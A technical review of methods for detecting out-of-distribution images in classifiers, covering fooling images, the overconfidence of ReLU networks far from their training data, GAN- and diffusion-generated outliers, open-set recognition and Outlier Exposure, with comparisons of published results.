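*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) produced images of this kind with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly picked an image, altered it at random, and kept the result if the classifier assigned some class a higher confidence than it had for any earlier image. One version changed pixels individually, which produced images like television static. The other evolved small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns such as stripes and grids.

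| Classifier | What the search varied | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST digits | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The MNIST images look nothing like handwritten digits. On ImageNet, the pixel search usually failed, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes it found static that the network assigned to the class with at least 99% confidence. The network's 88% confidence on patterns is similar to its confidence on natural photographs.

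Many of the patterns contain some feature of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has orange against blue. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns only what separates one class from the others, and that it divides the space of all possible images among its classes. The region it assigns to baseballs is then far larger than the part that baseball photographs occupy. An image deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it doesn't resemble a photograph of a baseball.

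Another reason is that a typical ImageNet network reduces the 150,528 numbers in an image to 512 features before it computes the class scores, so very different images can end up with the same features. In *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020) altered a chest X-ray until its features nearly matched those of an ImageNet photo. They repeated this for 1,000 photos, and the network's confidence then separated the X-rays from the photos with an AUROC of only 0.64.

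### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the theorem behind Vernekar and colleagues' objection to the boundary GAN. Multiplying all the pixel values of an image $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves the image along a straight ray away from the origin. For almost every starting image, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as $\alpha$ grows.

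The proof relies on the network's linear regions being convex. A straight line between two points in a convex region stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

Inside that last region, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k + a_k$, where $s_k$ is the slope of the score along the ray and $a_k$ is a constant. If class $m$ has the steepest slope, its probability is

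$$p_m = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq m} e^{-\alpha (s_m - s_k) + a_k - a_m}}$$

Every difference $s_m - s_k$ is positive, so as the distance grows, every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the probability goes to 1. With two classes and a score gap of 0.5 times the distance, confidence is 0.62 at distance 1 and 0.993 at distance 10. If the scores are divided by a constant greater than 1 before softmax, confidence still goes to 1, but it takes a larger distance to reach the same level.

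The theorem requires a piecewise linear network, which can include ReLU units, convolutions and the usual kinds of pooling. It also requires that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region. Training doesn't enforce this, but an exact match is very unlikely. The word "almost" excludes rays along which two classes tie for the steepest slope. The theorem also assumes unbounded inputs, a condition images don't meet because pixel values are bounded.

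Hein and colleagues checked how much the last condition matters. They multiplied images of uniform random noise by increasing factors until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the clipped images, but each classifier still gave at least 98.7% of them more than 95% confidence. With a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about seven in eight pixel values to the maximum, so the images are nearly blank.

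### What a confidence threshold does with these images

A detector that accepts images above a confidence threshold will accept the images that such a search finds. The threshold can help reject plain random noise, but not noise that a search has altered to raise the classifier's confidence. Hein and colleagues took noise images and changed each pixel value by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make a CIFAR-10 classifier more confident. Its average confidence on the altered noise reached 100%, compared with 94.9% on real test photographs. The AUROC was 0.035, which means the detector ranked the altered noise as more familiar than a real photograph in over 96% of pairs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of real photographs, the detector accepted all of the altered noise.

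Using several classifiers gives only partial protection. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the outputs of three ImageNet networks with different designs, and an evolutionary algorithm still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes. They point out that someone could use such images against a face-recognition security camera, and that a person nearby might not notice anything suspicious.

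### How ConfGAN turns the search into training

Evolving images takes thousands of generations, and the result applies to one fixed classifier. ConfGAN trains a generator to do the searching while the classifier learns from what it finds. In the notation used for the boundary GAN, its objective is

$$\max_G \max_D \; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{P_G(x)}\left[KL\left(P_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{U}(y)\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}(x)}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G(x)}\left[\log(1-D(x))\right]$$

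ConfGAN's generator maximises this loss, whereas Lee and colleagues' generator minimises one of nearly the same form. The first term is large when the classifier puts most of its probability on one class, so ConfGAN's generator is trained to produce images that the classifier is confident about. The classifier still minimises the confidence loss. Sricharan and Srivastava twice write "low entropy" (concentrated probabilities) where their equations require high entropy (evenly spread probabilities), but the equations are unambiguous.

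The switch also changes the last term. In a standard GAN, the discriminator raises $\log(1-D(x))$ and the generator lowers it. In ConfGAN, the generator also raises it, by making images that are easy to recognise as generated, so no term keeps the images close to the training data.

The next table shows this for four images that a digit generator might make, with $\beta$ set to 1. The values are again invented, and the generator is now trained to maximize the score.

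| Generated image | $D(x)$ | $\log(1-D(x))$ | KL | Generator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clean 7, 91% confidence | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.80 | 1.11 |
| Half of a 7, 91% confidence | 0.1 | −0.11 | 1.80 | 1.69 |
| A stray pen stroke, classifier unsure | 0.4 | −0.51 | 0.10 | −0.41 |
| Random static, 91% confidence | 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The stray stroke, which scored best for the boundary GAN, scores worst here. The static scores highest, followed by the half digit. Once the discriminator gives every generated image a probability near 0, the last term is close to its maximum and has little further effect, so the generator is trained almost entirely to increase the classifier's confidence.

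Sricharan and Srivastava see the wider range as an advantage, because ConfGAN can generate images far beyond the edge of the training data. Vernekar and colleagues nevertheless group ConfGAN with the boundary GAN, and say that both rely on uncertainty spreading outwards from the edge. That criticism fits ConfGAN less well, because its generator is rewarded for making distant images if the classifier is overconfident about them, and the classifier can then learn from those images.

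Another weakness is that the objective doesn't reward variety. The generator could do well by producing many copies of one image the classifier is confident about, then switching to another once the classifier has learned to be unsure about the first. An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that a similar cycle can continue for many rounds. They put their evolved images into an extra "fooling" class, retrained the MNIST classifier and evolved new images against it. After 15 rounds, the classifier could still be fooled with 99.99% confidence.

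### Why the generator uses the reverse KL

For its classifier, ConfGAN keeps the KL that Lee and colleagues chose, $KL(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P)$. For its generator it uses the reverse, which for $K$ classes is

$$KL(P\,\|\,\mathcal{U}) = \ln K + \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

The sum is never positive, so the reverse KL is at most $\ln K$. It equals $\ln K$ only when one class has all the probability.

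The original KL has no such ceiling, so it is a poor objective for a generator to maximise. Suppose a digit classifier gives an image a probability of $10^{-20}$ for "3" and about 0.11 for each of the other nine digits. This prediction rules out one digit but doesn't favour any of the others. For this image, the original KL is 4.28 and the reverse KL is only 0.11. An image classified with 91% confidence has an original KL of just 1.85. A generator could therefore keep increasing the original KL by making a single class ever less likely, without raising confidence. Sricharan and Srivastava say they made the change because the generator maximises the term, but they don't spell out this reasoning.

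The classifier, by contrast, must learn quickly from images about which it is badly overconfident, and Sricharan and Srivastava note that the original KL gives it stronger gradients. With ten classes and 99.99% confidence, lowering the top score reduces the original KL at a rate of 0.90 but the reverse KL at a rate of only 0.001, so training on the reverse KL would hardly correct the classifier's worst errors.

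### What ConfGAN achieved

The first experiment used EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in 47 classes, with pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST as the OOD images. The boundary GAN produced what look like complete characters, while ConfGAN produced clearly drawn but incomplete ones. A classifier trained with ConfGAN detected the clothes much better than one trained with the boundary GAN, and nearly as well as one trained on Fashion-MNIST itself.

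The fragments are surprising because the objective would reward static even more if the classifier labelled it confidently. The classifier probably learns quickly to be unsure about static, which resembles nothing it has to label. Learning to be unsure about half a letter is harder, because the classifier must stay confident about the whole letter. Competition between the generator and the classifier may therefore bring the images back towards the data, even though no term in the loss rewards this.

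The second experiment followed Lee and colleagues' set-up, with a VGGNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on OOD images from SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN. ConfGAN beat the boundary GAN on all three, with an average AUROC gain of about 12%. It also beat the other methods, except that a classifier trained on SVHN detected SVHN images better.

These results are promising but hard to judge. The short workshop paper gives most of its results as plots, and it is unclear whether the 12% gain is in percentage points. Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 75.1% for their GAN on LSUN. A gain of 12 points would bring that to about 87%, and a relative gain of 12% to about 84%. Sricharan and Srivastava also don't explain how they chose $\beta$, which was 1 for the characters and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. This matters because Lee and colleagues tuned theirs on images from each OOD dataset. None of the tests used near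 OOD images, and clothes look nothing like handwriting.

### Looking for images that are both close and confident

*CODEs* (Tang, Miao et al., 2021) aims to generate OOD images that are close to the training data, and therefore hard for a classifier to tell apart from it. First, it cuts training images into quarters and combines four quarters from different images into a new one. The four can't all come from the same class, so the result might join parts of a cat, a truck and two birds. Then a GAN makes these combined images look more natural.

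The generator in this GAN takes a patchwork as its input instead of random numbers, and two losses shape its output. A standard adversarial loss pulls the image towards the training data. The other, the Chamfer distance, ties it to the patchwork:

$$\sum_{i} \min_{j} \|\hat{x}_i - \bar{x}_j\|^2 + \sum_{j} \min_{i} \|\hat{x}_i - \bar{x}_j\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the colour of a pixel in the output and $\bar{x}_j$ is the colour of a pixel in the patchwork. Each output pixel must have a similar colour somewhere in the patchwork, and vice versa. Position doesn't matter, so the generator can rearrange the pixels without penalty.

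Tang and colleagues argue that the output stays OOD partly because it keeps the patchwork's pixel colours. This is a weak safeguard, because cutting up and shuffling a photograph of a cat doesn't change its colours. A patchwork may also have three quarters from cats and one from a truck, which could leave a recognisable cat. They argue more convincingly that the GAN has trouble matching the training data while also satisfying the Chamfer distance, and that they could not assign the images to any class by eye.

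The GAN brought the images closer to the training data, as Tang and colleagues measured with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a pretrained network computes for two collections of images. For CIFAR-10, the distance to the training images fell from 50.5 for the patchworks to 36.5 for the finished images. The classifier's average confidence rose only from 72.5% to 74.8%, compared with 98.4% on real CIFAR-10 images. A similar classifier averaged 79.5% on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-100. The method therefore finds images close to the training data, but the classifier isn't unusually confident about them. This is unsurprising because the method's loss doesn't include a classifier.

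During training, an enhanced version also searches the neighbourhood of each generated image for the variant that the classifier gives the highest confidence, and trains the classifier to give that variant low confidence.

### Does the lower confidence carry over?

Training on generated images is useful only if the classifier also becomes less confident about OOD images it hasn't seen. Training on real outliers doesn't guarantee this. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Lee and colleagues trained on SVHN outliers rejected 99.8% of SVHN images but got no better at rejecting other photographs.

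Retraining a classifier on fooling images often helps only against similar images. Retraining on evolved patterns failed on MNIST but worked on ImageNet, where median confidence on newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, made with the same kind of pattern-drawing network, into the "fooling" class, because it had learned the visual style of the image generator.

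Hein and colleagues saw something similar with noise. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about random noise cut its average confidence on SVHN from 80% to 33%, but its confidence on CIFAR-100 stayed at 76%. The classifier was still 98.5% confident on noise optimised for high confidence. That fell to 11% when they searched during training for the noise the classifier was most confident about. This supports ConfGAN's central idea of finding the classifier's worst errors and training on them, at least for images of the same kind.

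In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) instead train on a large, varied collection of real photographs. Tang and colleagues compared this with their own method and with the noise search. The table gives the average confidence of CIFAR-10 classifiers. Lower is better in every row except the first.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise search | CODEs | CODEs with search | Real photographs |
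|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 96.8% | 88.9% |
| SVHN | 73.4% | 70.7% | 62.4% | 47.2% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.5% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 59.5% | 21.6% |
| LSUN classrooms | 73.4% | 75.9% | 64.1% | 53.7% | 10.6% |
| Optimised noise | 100.0% | 11.2% | 15.8% | 10.3% | 100.0% |

Training on CODEs lowered confidence on all three unseen photographic datasets, and searching for confident variants at least roughly doubled the effect. Classification error rose only from 5.4% to 5.5% with the search. Training on real photographs lowered confidence much further, but it also made the classifier less confident about CIFAR-10 itself and gave no protection against optimised noise. The noise-search column deserves some caution, because Hein and colleagues' own version of that method reduced confidence on SVHN to 26%.

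Lowering average confidence doesn't always improve detection much. When Tang and colleagues added CODEs to a CIFAR-10 classifier already trained on real photographs, FPR95 fell only from 8.5% to 8.0%.

Among GANs that use the classifier in their loss, the most direct evidence is about the boundary GAN. Hendrycks and colleagues trained it with its default settings and used a single classifier for all the OOD datasets, which removes the advantage of tuning on each one. For CIFAR-10, AUROC rose only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and FPR95, here with OOD images as the positive class, worsened from 32.3% to 37.3%. Further training on real photographs brought AUROC to 97.2% and FPR95 to 11.8%. This test did not include ConfGAN, so its larger reported gain has no comparable check.

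Hendrycks and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of real photographs to their variety. A CIFAR-10 classifier exposed to 30 classes of outliers detected OOD images clearly better than one exposed to 10. When they gave more weight to the most difficult outliers, detection improved on the hardest test images but became slightly worse on images such as noise. A generator that concentrates on images the classifier is confident about might involve the same trade-off.

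Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, change the model so that it doesn't rely only on what it learned in training carrying over to new images. They add two estimates of how common an image is, one for the training data and one for everything else. They then mix the classifier's probabilities with uniform ones, weighting the two in proportion to these estimates. Suppose there are ten classes, the classifier gives 99.9% to one of them, and the second estimate is 99 times the first. The final confidence is then 0.01 × 99.9% + 0.99 × 10%, or about 11%. They prove that confidence approaches the uniform level far from the training data, and that it stays low throughout a region around a given noise image.

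That guarantee doesn't extend to photographs. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, a CIFAR-10 classifier of this type, trained with only noise as outliers, had 10% confidence on optimised noise, the lowest possible with ten classes. Its average confidence on SVHN's photos of house numbers was 74.1%, slightly higher than with ordinary training.

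## Generated images as stand-ins for unknown classes

Lee and colleagues, and later Sricharan and Srivastava, trained classifiers to assign equal probability to every class when given a generated image. Other researchers add an "unknown" class to the classifier and use generated images as training examples for that class.

### Open-set recognition

In open-set recognition, a classifier must either assign an image to the correct training class or label it "none of these". The task combines OOD detection with ordinary classification. Researchers usually build a test by splitting one dataset, for example by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and treating the other four as unknown. Known and unknown images then come from the same source, so the unknown ones are near-OOD.

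Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, point out another difference from OOD detection. Work on OOD detection often allows real outliers in training, whereas the strict open-set rules allow no extra data, even for choosing between versions of a model. Researchers following those rules have to make any examples of unknown classes they want to use.

OpenMax, a 2016 method for detecting images from unknown classes, needs no examples of those classes. For each known class, it averages the network's activations over correctly classified training images and measures how far each image's activations lie from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances. If a test image lies unusually far from a class's average, OpenMax lowers the score for that class and raises the score for "unknown".

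### Mixing known classes

Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017), in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, added generated examples to OpenMax and called the result G-OpenMax. They use a conditional GAN that takes each class label as a code, such as (0, 1, 0) for the second of three classes. After training, they give the generator mixed codes such as (0.6, −0.1, 0.5). They choose all but one of the numbers at random and set the last so that the total is 1. The generator should then produce images that have features of several classes but belong to none of them.

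An ordinary classifier filters the generated images. Ge and colleagues treat the class with the largest number in the code as the image's true class, and keep the image as "unknown" if the classifier predicts a different class. This filter can let images of known classes through. If the code is 0.6 for "3" and 0.5 for "5", the generator may draw a good 5. The classifier will label it 5, and the image will enter the "unknown" class because 3 has the larger number in the code.

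Ge and colleagues tested G-OpenMax on MNIST digits and on HASYv2, a collection of handwritten symbols, with 60 known classes and 35 unknown ones. At the best threshold for each method, G-OpenMax was nearly 10 percentage points more accurate than OpenMax on images of unknown classes. A generator trained on the digits 2 to 7 produced shapes resembling 8 and 9. On MNIST, a plain softmax classifier trained with the generated images did about as well as OpenMax, so the images were useful even without the Weibull step.

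Ge and colleagues saw no obvious improvement on ImageNet, where some mixtures were unrealistic blends and others collapsed into a single class. They suggest that the generator can recombine features that digits share, such as continuous strokes, but that ImageNet classes have too little in common.

### Counterfactual images

Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, start from a real image instead of a mixture and look for the most similar image that the classifier assigns to no known class. They take the term "counterfactual" from the philosopher David Lewis, who read "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" as a claim about the situation most like ours in which kangaroos have no tails.

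The method needs a way to move from images to latent vectors and back. Neal and colleagues train an encoder $E$, which turns an image into a latent vector, together with a generator $G$, which turns the vector back into an image. For each training image $x$, the two networks minimise

$$\|x - G(E(x))\|_1 - D(G(E(x)))$$

The first term is the total pixel difference between the original image and the rebuilt one. It also makes the generator less likely to lose variety, because the generator has to rebuild every training image. In the second term, $D$ is a discriminator whose score is high for realistic images and can be any number, not just one between 0 and 1.

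They also train an ordinary classifier $C_K$ on the $K$ known classes. To make a counterfactual image, they pick a training image, encode it, and use gradient descent to search for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \|z - E(x)\|_2^2 + \log\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{C_K(G(z))_i}\right)$$

The first term penalises distance from the original image's latent vector. The second term is small only if the classifier gives every known class a low score. This term equals the negative log-probability of "unknown" when that class has a fixed score of zero, which contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the sum.

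Scores of 2, 0.5 and 0 make the second term 2.40, while scores of −3, −4.5 and −5 make it 0.07. Softmax confidence is the same in both cases, so a search that only lowered confidence would not favor either set. But fixing the "unknown" score at zero is a convention, because ordinary training does not determine the overall level of a classifier's scores.

The two terms also determine how far the search goes. If a latent vector at distance 1 lowers the scores from the first set to the second, the distance term rises by 1 and the other term falls by about 2.3, so the total falls and the search accepts the move. At distance 2, the distance term would rise by 4, so the search would reject the same change in scores. This keeps the images close to the training data, but the search can stop while the image still shows its original class, and the method has no later step to check for this.

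Neal and colleagues generate 6,400 such images for each experiment and label them all "unknown". They then train a new classifier with $K+1$ classes on the real and generated images, starting from the old classifier's weights. Their detection score is the probability of "unknown" minus the largest probability of any known class. An image with a probability of 0.5 for "unknown" and 0.45 for "cat" scores only 0.05, while one with 0.5 for "unknown" and 0.1 for each of five known classes scores 0.4.

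They compared the method with plain confidence, OpenMax and their own version of G-OpenMax, which mixes the latent vectors of two training images and keeps results with confidence below 0.5. For MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, they trained on six classes and held out four. For CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, they trained on four non-animal classes from CIFAR-10 and took the unknown images from 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes. For TinyImageNet, they used 20 known classes out of 200. The table gives AUROC averaged over five random choices of classes.

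| Test | Plain confidence | OpenMax | G-OpenMax variant | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| SVHN | 88.6% | 89.4% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 69.5% | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6% | 81.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5% | 79.6% | 81.9% | 82.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7% | 57.6% | 58.0% | 58.6% |

Counterfactual images scored highest in every comparison, but the gains were small. On CIFAR-10, they beat OpenMax by 0.4 points, while the standard deviation across the five choices of classes was 3.8 points. On TinyImageNet, every method was close to chance.

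Part of the gain may also come from better overall classification, since the extra training images raised accuracy on the known CIFAR-10 classes from 80.1% to 82.1%. Vaze and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy on known classes strongly predicts how well it detects unknown ones, with a correlation of 0.95 across the standard small datasets. They improved a plain classifier with longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and softened labels, and used its largest logit as the detection score. This classifier beat the best published results on four of six standard tests without any generated outliers.

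### Editing a photograph with a diffusion model

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents SynOOD, which also alters a training image until a classifier no longer recognises it. SynOOD uses Stable Diffusion instead of a GAN, so it can work with ImageNet photographs.

First, LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, lists what a photograph contains apart from its main object. For a photograph of a panda, the list might be bamboo, a tourist, a leaf and a railing. The list becomes the prompt for a version of Stable Diffusion made to fill in parts of pictures. This model adds random noise to the photograph and then removes it in 20 steps, following the prompt. Enough of the original remains to preserve the setting and style, but bamboo or leaves may replace the panda.

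An ImageNet classifier then computes the energy of the new image, which is high when the scores for all classes are low. SynOOD adjusts the initial noise according to this energy and generates the image again, three times in all. Calculating exactly how the noise affects the energy would take a lot of computation, so the method uses an approximation that skips the denoising steps. The printed loss seems to have a sign error, because lowering it would raise the class scores and make the image more familiar, while Li, Jiang and colleagues describe the main object gradually disappearing.

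SynOOD's 50,000 generated images improve NegLabel, a detector that uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. NegLabel compares each image with the ImageNet class names and with about 11,000 "negative" labels for other things. The image's score is its similarity to the class names divided by its similarity to both groups together. SynOOD assigns each generated image to a negative label, then trains a small layer on top of CLIP's image encoder and adjusts the stored features of about half the negative labels.

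| OOD images | NegLabel: AUROC | SynOOD: AUROC | NegLabel: FPR95 | SynOOD: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 99.5% | 99.6% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| SUN (scenes) | 95.5% | 95.8% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Places (scenes) | 91.6% | 97.4% | 35.6% | 12.1% |
| Textures | 90.2% | 95.3% | 43.6% | 22.9% |
| Average of these four | 94.2% | 97.0% | 25.4% | 14.3% |
| OpenOOD near sets | 75.5% | 77.6% | 74.7% | 71.7% |
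| OpenOOD far sets | 94.3% | 96.2% | 25.7% | 17.1% |

Nearly all the average gain came from Places and Textures. Results on SUN, which consists of scenes like Places, hardly changed. FPR95 fell by 9 points on the far sets but only 3 on the near sets, even though the method is meant to help with images close to the training data. Several detectors had a higher AUROC than SynOOD on the near sets, up to 82.2%, but they were trained on all of ImageNet, while SynOOD used only 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

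Li, Jiang and colleagues also trained with images that a diffusion model generated directly from the negative labels. These images lowered average FPR95 only to 21.9%, so starting from training photographs and following the energy helped. But the experiment changed the prompt, the starting point and the energy guidance together, so it does not show how much the guidance contributed.

The images may not all be OOD either. One example shows a cheeseburger taken apart, which some people might still call a cheeseburger. The background objects in the prompts could also belong to one of ImageNet's other 999 classes.

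### When generated outliers are too easy

Kong and Ramanan (2021) argue in *OpenGAN* that generated images may be too easy for a classifier to recognise as outliers. The classifier could learn to spot traces of the generator, which would not help it with real photographs of unknown classes. In their experiments, discriminators separated generated images from real ones much more easily than they separated unknown classes from known ones, and performance on the first task did not predict performance on the second.

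Training the generator to fool the discriminator makes its images harder to tell from real ones, but the discriminator of a perfectly trained GAN gives every image the same score, so it can't separate known classes from unknown ones. Even before that point, the discriminator has to reject generated images that show known classes. Kong and Ramanan report that the digits in their generated images belonged to the training classes.

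OpenGAN trains the discriminator on real outliers as well as generated ones:

$$\max_D \min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{closed}}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{open}}[\log(1-D(x))] + \lambda_G\, \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

"Closed" refers to images of the known classes and "open" to real outliers. The weights $\lambda_o$ and $\lambda_G$ set how much the real and generated outliers count. Setting $\lambda_o = 0$ and $\lambda_G = 1$ gives the standard GAN objective. Kong and Ramanan call the version without real training outliers OpenGAN-0.

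They make three changes to the usual way of using a GAN for this task:

- The discriminator itself is the detector. It accepts or rejects each image, and the original classifier labels the accepted ones.
- The generator produces features instead of images. For small photographs, these are the 512 numbers that a trained classifier computes just before its class scores. The GAN no longer has to draw convincing pixels, and the discriminator can use what the classifier has already learned.
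- Real outliers decide when to stop. Kong and Ramanan save the discriminator at many points during training (checkpoints) and keep the one that best separates known images from a set of real outliers. Neither the last checkpoint nor the one with the lowest training error worked for OpenGAN-0.

### Separating the three changes

Kong and Ramanan first ran the standard open-set tests, with no real outliers in the training loss. The table gives AUROC. Both discriminator rows use a checkpoint selected using real outliers.

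| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 97.7% | 88.6% | 75.7% | 57.7% |
| Counterfactual images | 98.8% | 91.0% | 69.9% | 58.6% |
| Distance to nearest training image, on features | 98.1% | 88.8% | 80.1% | 69.2% |
| OpenGAN-0 discriminator, on pixels | 98.7% | 88.1% | 97.1% | 79.5% |
| OpenGAN-0 discriminator, on features | 99.9% | 98.8% | 97.3% | 90.7% |

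Training the discriminator on features instead of pixels made a large difference on SVHN and TinyImageNet but almost none on CIFAR-10, where the pixel discriminator already did far better than the other methods. The discriminator also contributed to the results, since measuring distances between features did much worse than training a discriminator on them.

Another experiment used a BiGAN, a GAN with an added encoder, which can detect unknown images by how badly it reconstructs them as well as by its discriminator. On SVHN pixels, reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 82.2% and the discriminator reached 88.0%. On SVHN features, they reached 97.6% and 99.3%, so moving from pixels to features raised AUROC more than switching to the discriminator did. On CIFAR-10 pixels, switching to the discriminator raised AUROC from 92.4% to 96.8%.

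The choice of checkpoint is harder to justify. Discriminators did best partway through training, and how well they recognised generated images did not show when to stop. Kong and Ramanan solved this problem by using real outliers to choose the checkpoint, but in these tests they report AUROC on the validation set, with unknown images from the same held-out classes. Zhang and colleagues list OpenGAN among the papers that tuned on test samples, which makes results too optimistic. Vaze and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it uses real unknown images to select the model.

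A second set of experiments avoids this problem. The known images come from all 200 TinyImageNet classes, and the unknown ones come from CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST or Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. Kong and Ramanan used one of these four datasets for training or choosing a checkpoint, then tested on each of the four. Their published averages include cases where the test dataset was the one already used for training or choosing a checkpoint. The average AUROCs below exclude those cases.

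| Outliers in the training loss | On pixels | On features |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 51% | 89% |
| Generated only (OpenGAN-0) | 94% | 98% |
| Real and generated | 96% | 98% |

A pixel-based classifier trained only on real outliers from one dataset did no better than chance on the other three. Generated outliers prevented most of this failure, even when the real outliers used to choose the checkpoint all came from a different dataset. When training included both real and generated outliers, Kong and Ramanan could simply use the last checkpoint.

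These tests are easier than they seem because the unknown images come from different sources than the known ones. MNIST digits and street scenes look little like TinyImageNet photographs. CIFAR-10 images look more similar, but the two collections share some classes, so Zhang and colleagues removed the overlapping TinyImageNet photographs from their benchmark. A detector that separates the two almost perfectly is therefore probably reacting partly to how the images look, as well as what they show. The CIFAR-10 images had been enlarged from 32 to 64 pixels across, which would leave them blurry.

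### Training on real outliers

Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a large collection of real images in place of a generator. It fine-tunes a trained classifier for ten passes through the data. Apart from a constant, the loss is Lee and colleagues' confidence loss with $\beta$ set to 0.5, so the main difference between the two methods is where the outliers come from.

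For small images, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. For larger images, they came from the full ImageNet, which has roughly 22,000 classes, with the standard 1,000 removed. The table gives averages over many OOD test sets. FPR95 here treats OOD images as the positive class.

| Training data | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
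|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The outliers did not have to resemble the test images. A house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers became better at rejecting emojis and photographed letters. The method also did not need many images, since 50,000 worked almost as well as the full collection. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number, and using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped. Training images distorted with noise did not help either, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern. Kong and Ramanan fear that a classifier will memorise traces of a generator in a similar way.

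Real outliers can be contaminated too. Hendrycks and colleagues took training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of CIFAR, and removed the exact images that appear in CIFAR. Other pictures of cats and trucks could remain, as could scenes like those in the test sets. The code page for their method, *outlier exposure*, offers a cleaned set of 300,000 images without the CIFAR classes or the scene classes of Places and LSUN. Zhang and colleagues now require training outliers and test images to come from different classes. These classes overlapped in the first version of their benchmark, which turned detecting unknown classes into ordinary classification.

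### Can generated outliers replace real ones?

Hendrycks and colleagues compared real photographs with Lee and colleagues' boundary GAN and got better results with photographs on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 67.2% with plain confidence, 69.3% with the GAN-trained classifier, and 77.9% after that classifier was also trained on photographs. They did not train a classifier on photographs alone, so the comparison measures what photographs add to GAN images. It was also limited to small images, because that type of GAN could not reliably generate images like those in TinyImageNet or Places365.

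Mukhoti and colleagues report a more favourable result. They trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with one of three sets of outliers (SVHN, CIFAR-10 or their own generated near OOD images), tested them on TinyImageNet, and concluded that the generated images are useful for training as well as testing. But the real images were weak alternatives, because SVHN's house numbers are all alike and CIFAR-10 had hardly helped Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier. The experiment therefore does not show that generated images can match a large, varied collection of photographs. SynOOD does not show this either, because its comparisons do not include Outlier Exposure.

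The most informative evidence comes from Kong and Ramanan's experiment on labelling every pixel in street photographs. The standard evaluation for the Cityscapes dataset uses 19 classes, such as roads and cars, and they treated pixels from other labelled objects, such as strollers and wheelchairs, as unknown. Known and unknown pixels appear in the same photographs, so a detector cannot tell them apart by recognising differences between image sources.

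| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (plain confidence) | 72.1% |
| Generated features only | 70.9% |
| Real only | 86.1% |
| Real and generated features | 88.5% |

Generated features alone did slightly worse than plain confidence, and generated pixels did worse still, at 54.9%. Real outliers brought most of the improvement, and generated ones added 2.4 points. Generated features helped more when real outliers were scarce. With only 10 photographs supplying real unknown pixels, training on those pixels alone did worse than training on generated features alone, and training on both reached 76.1%. With 50 photographs, real outliers alone did better than generated features alone.

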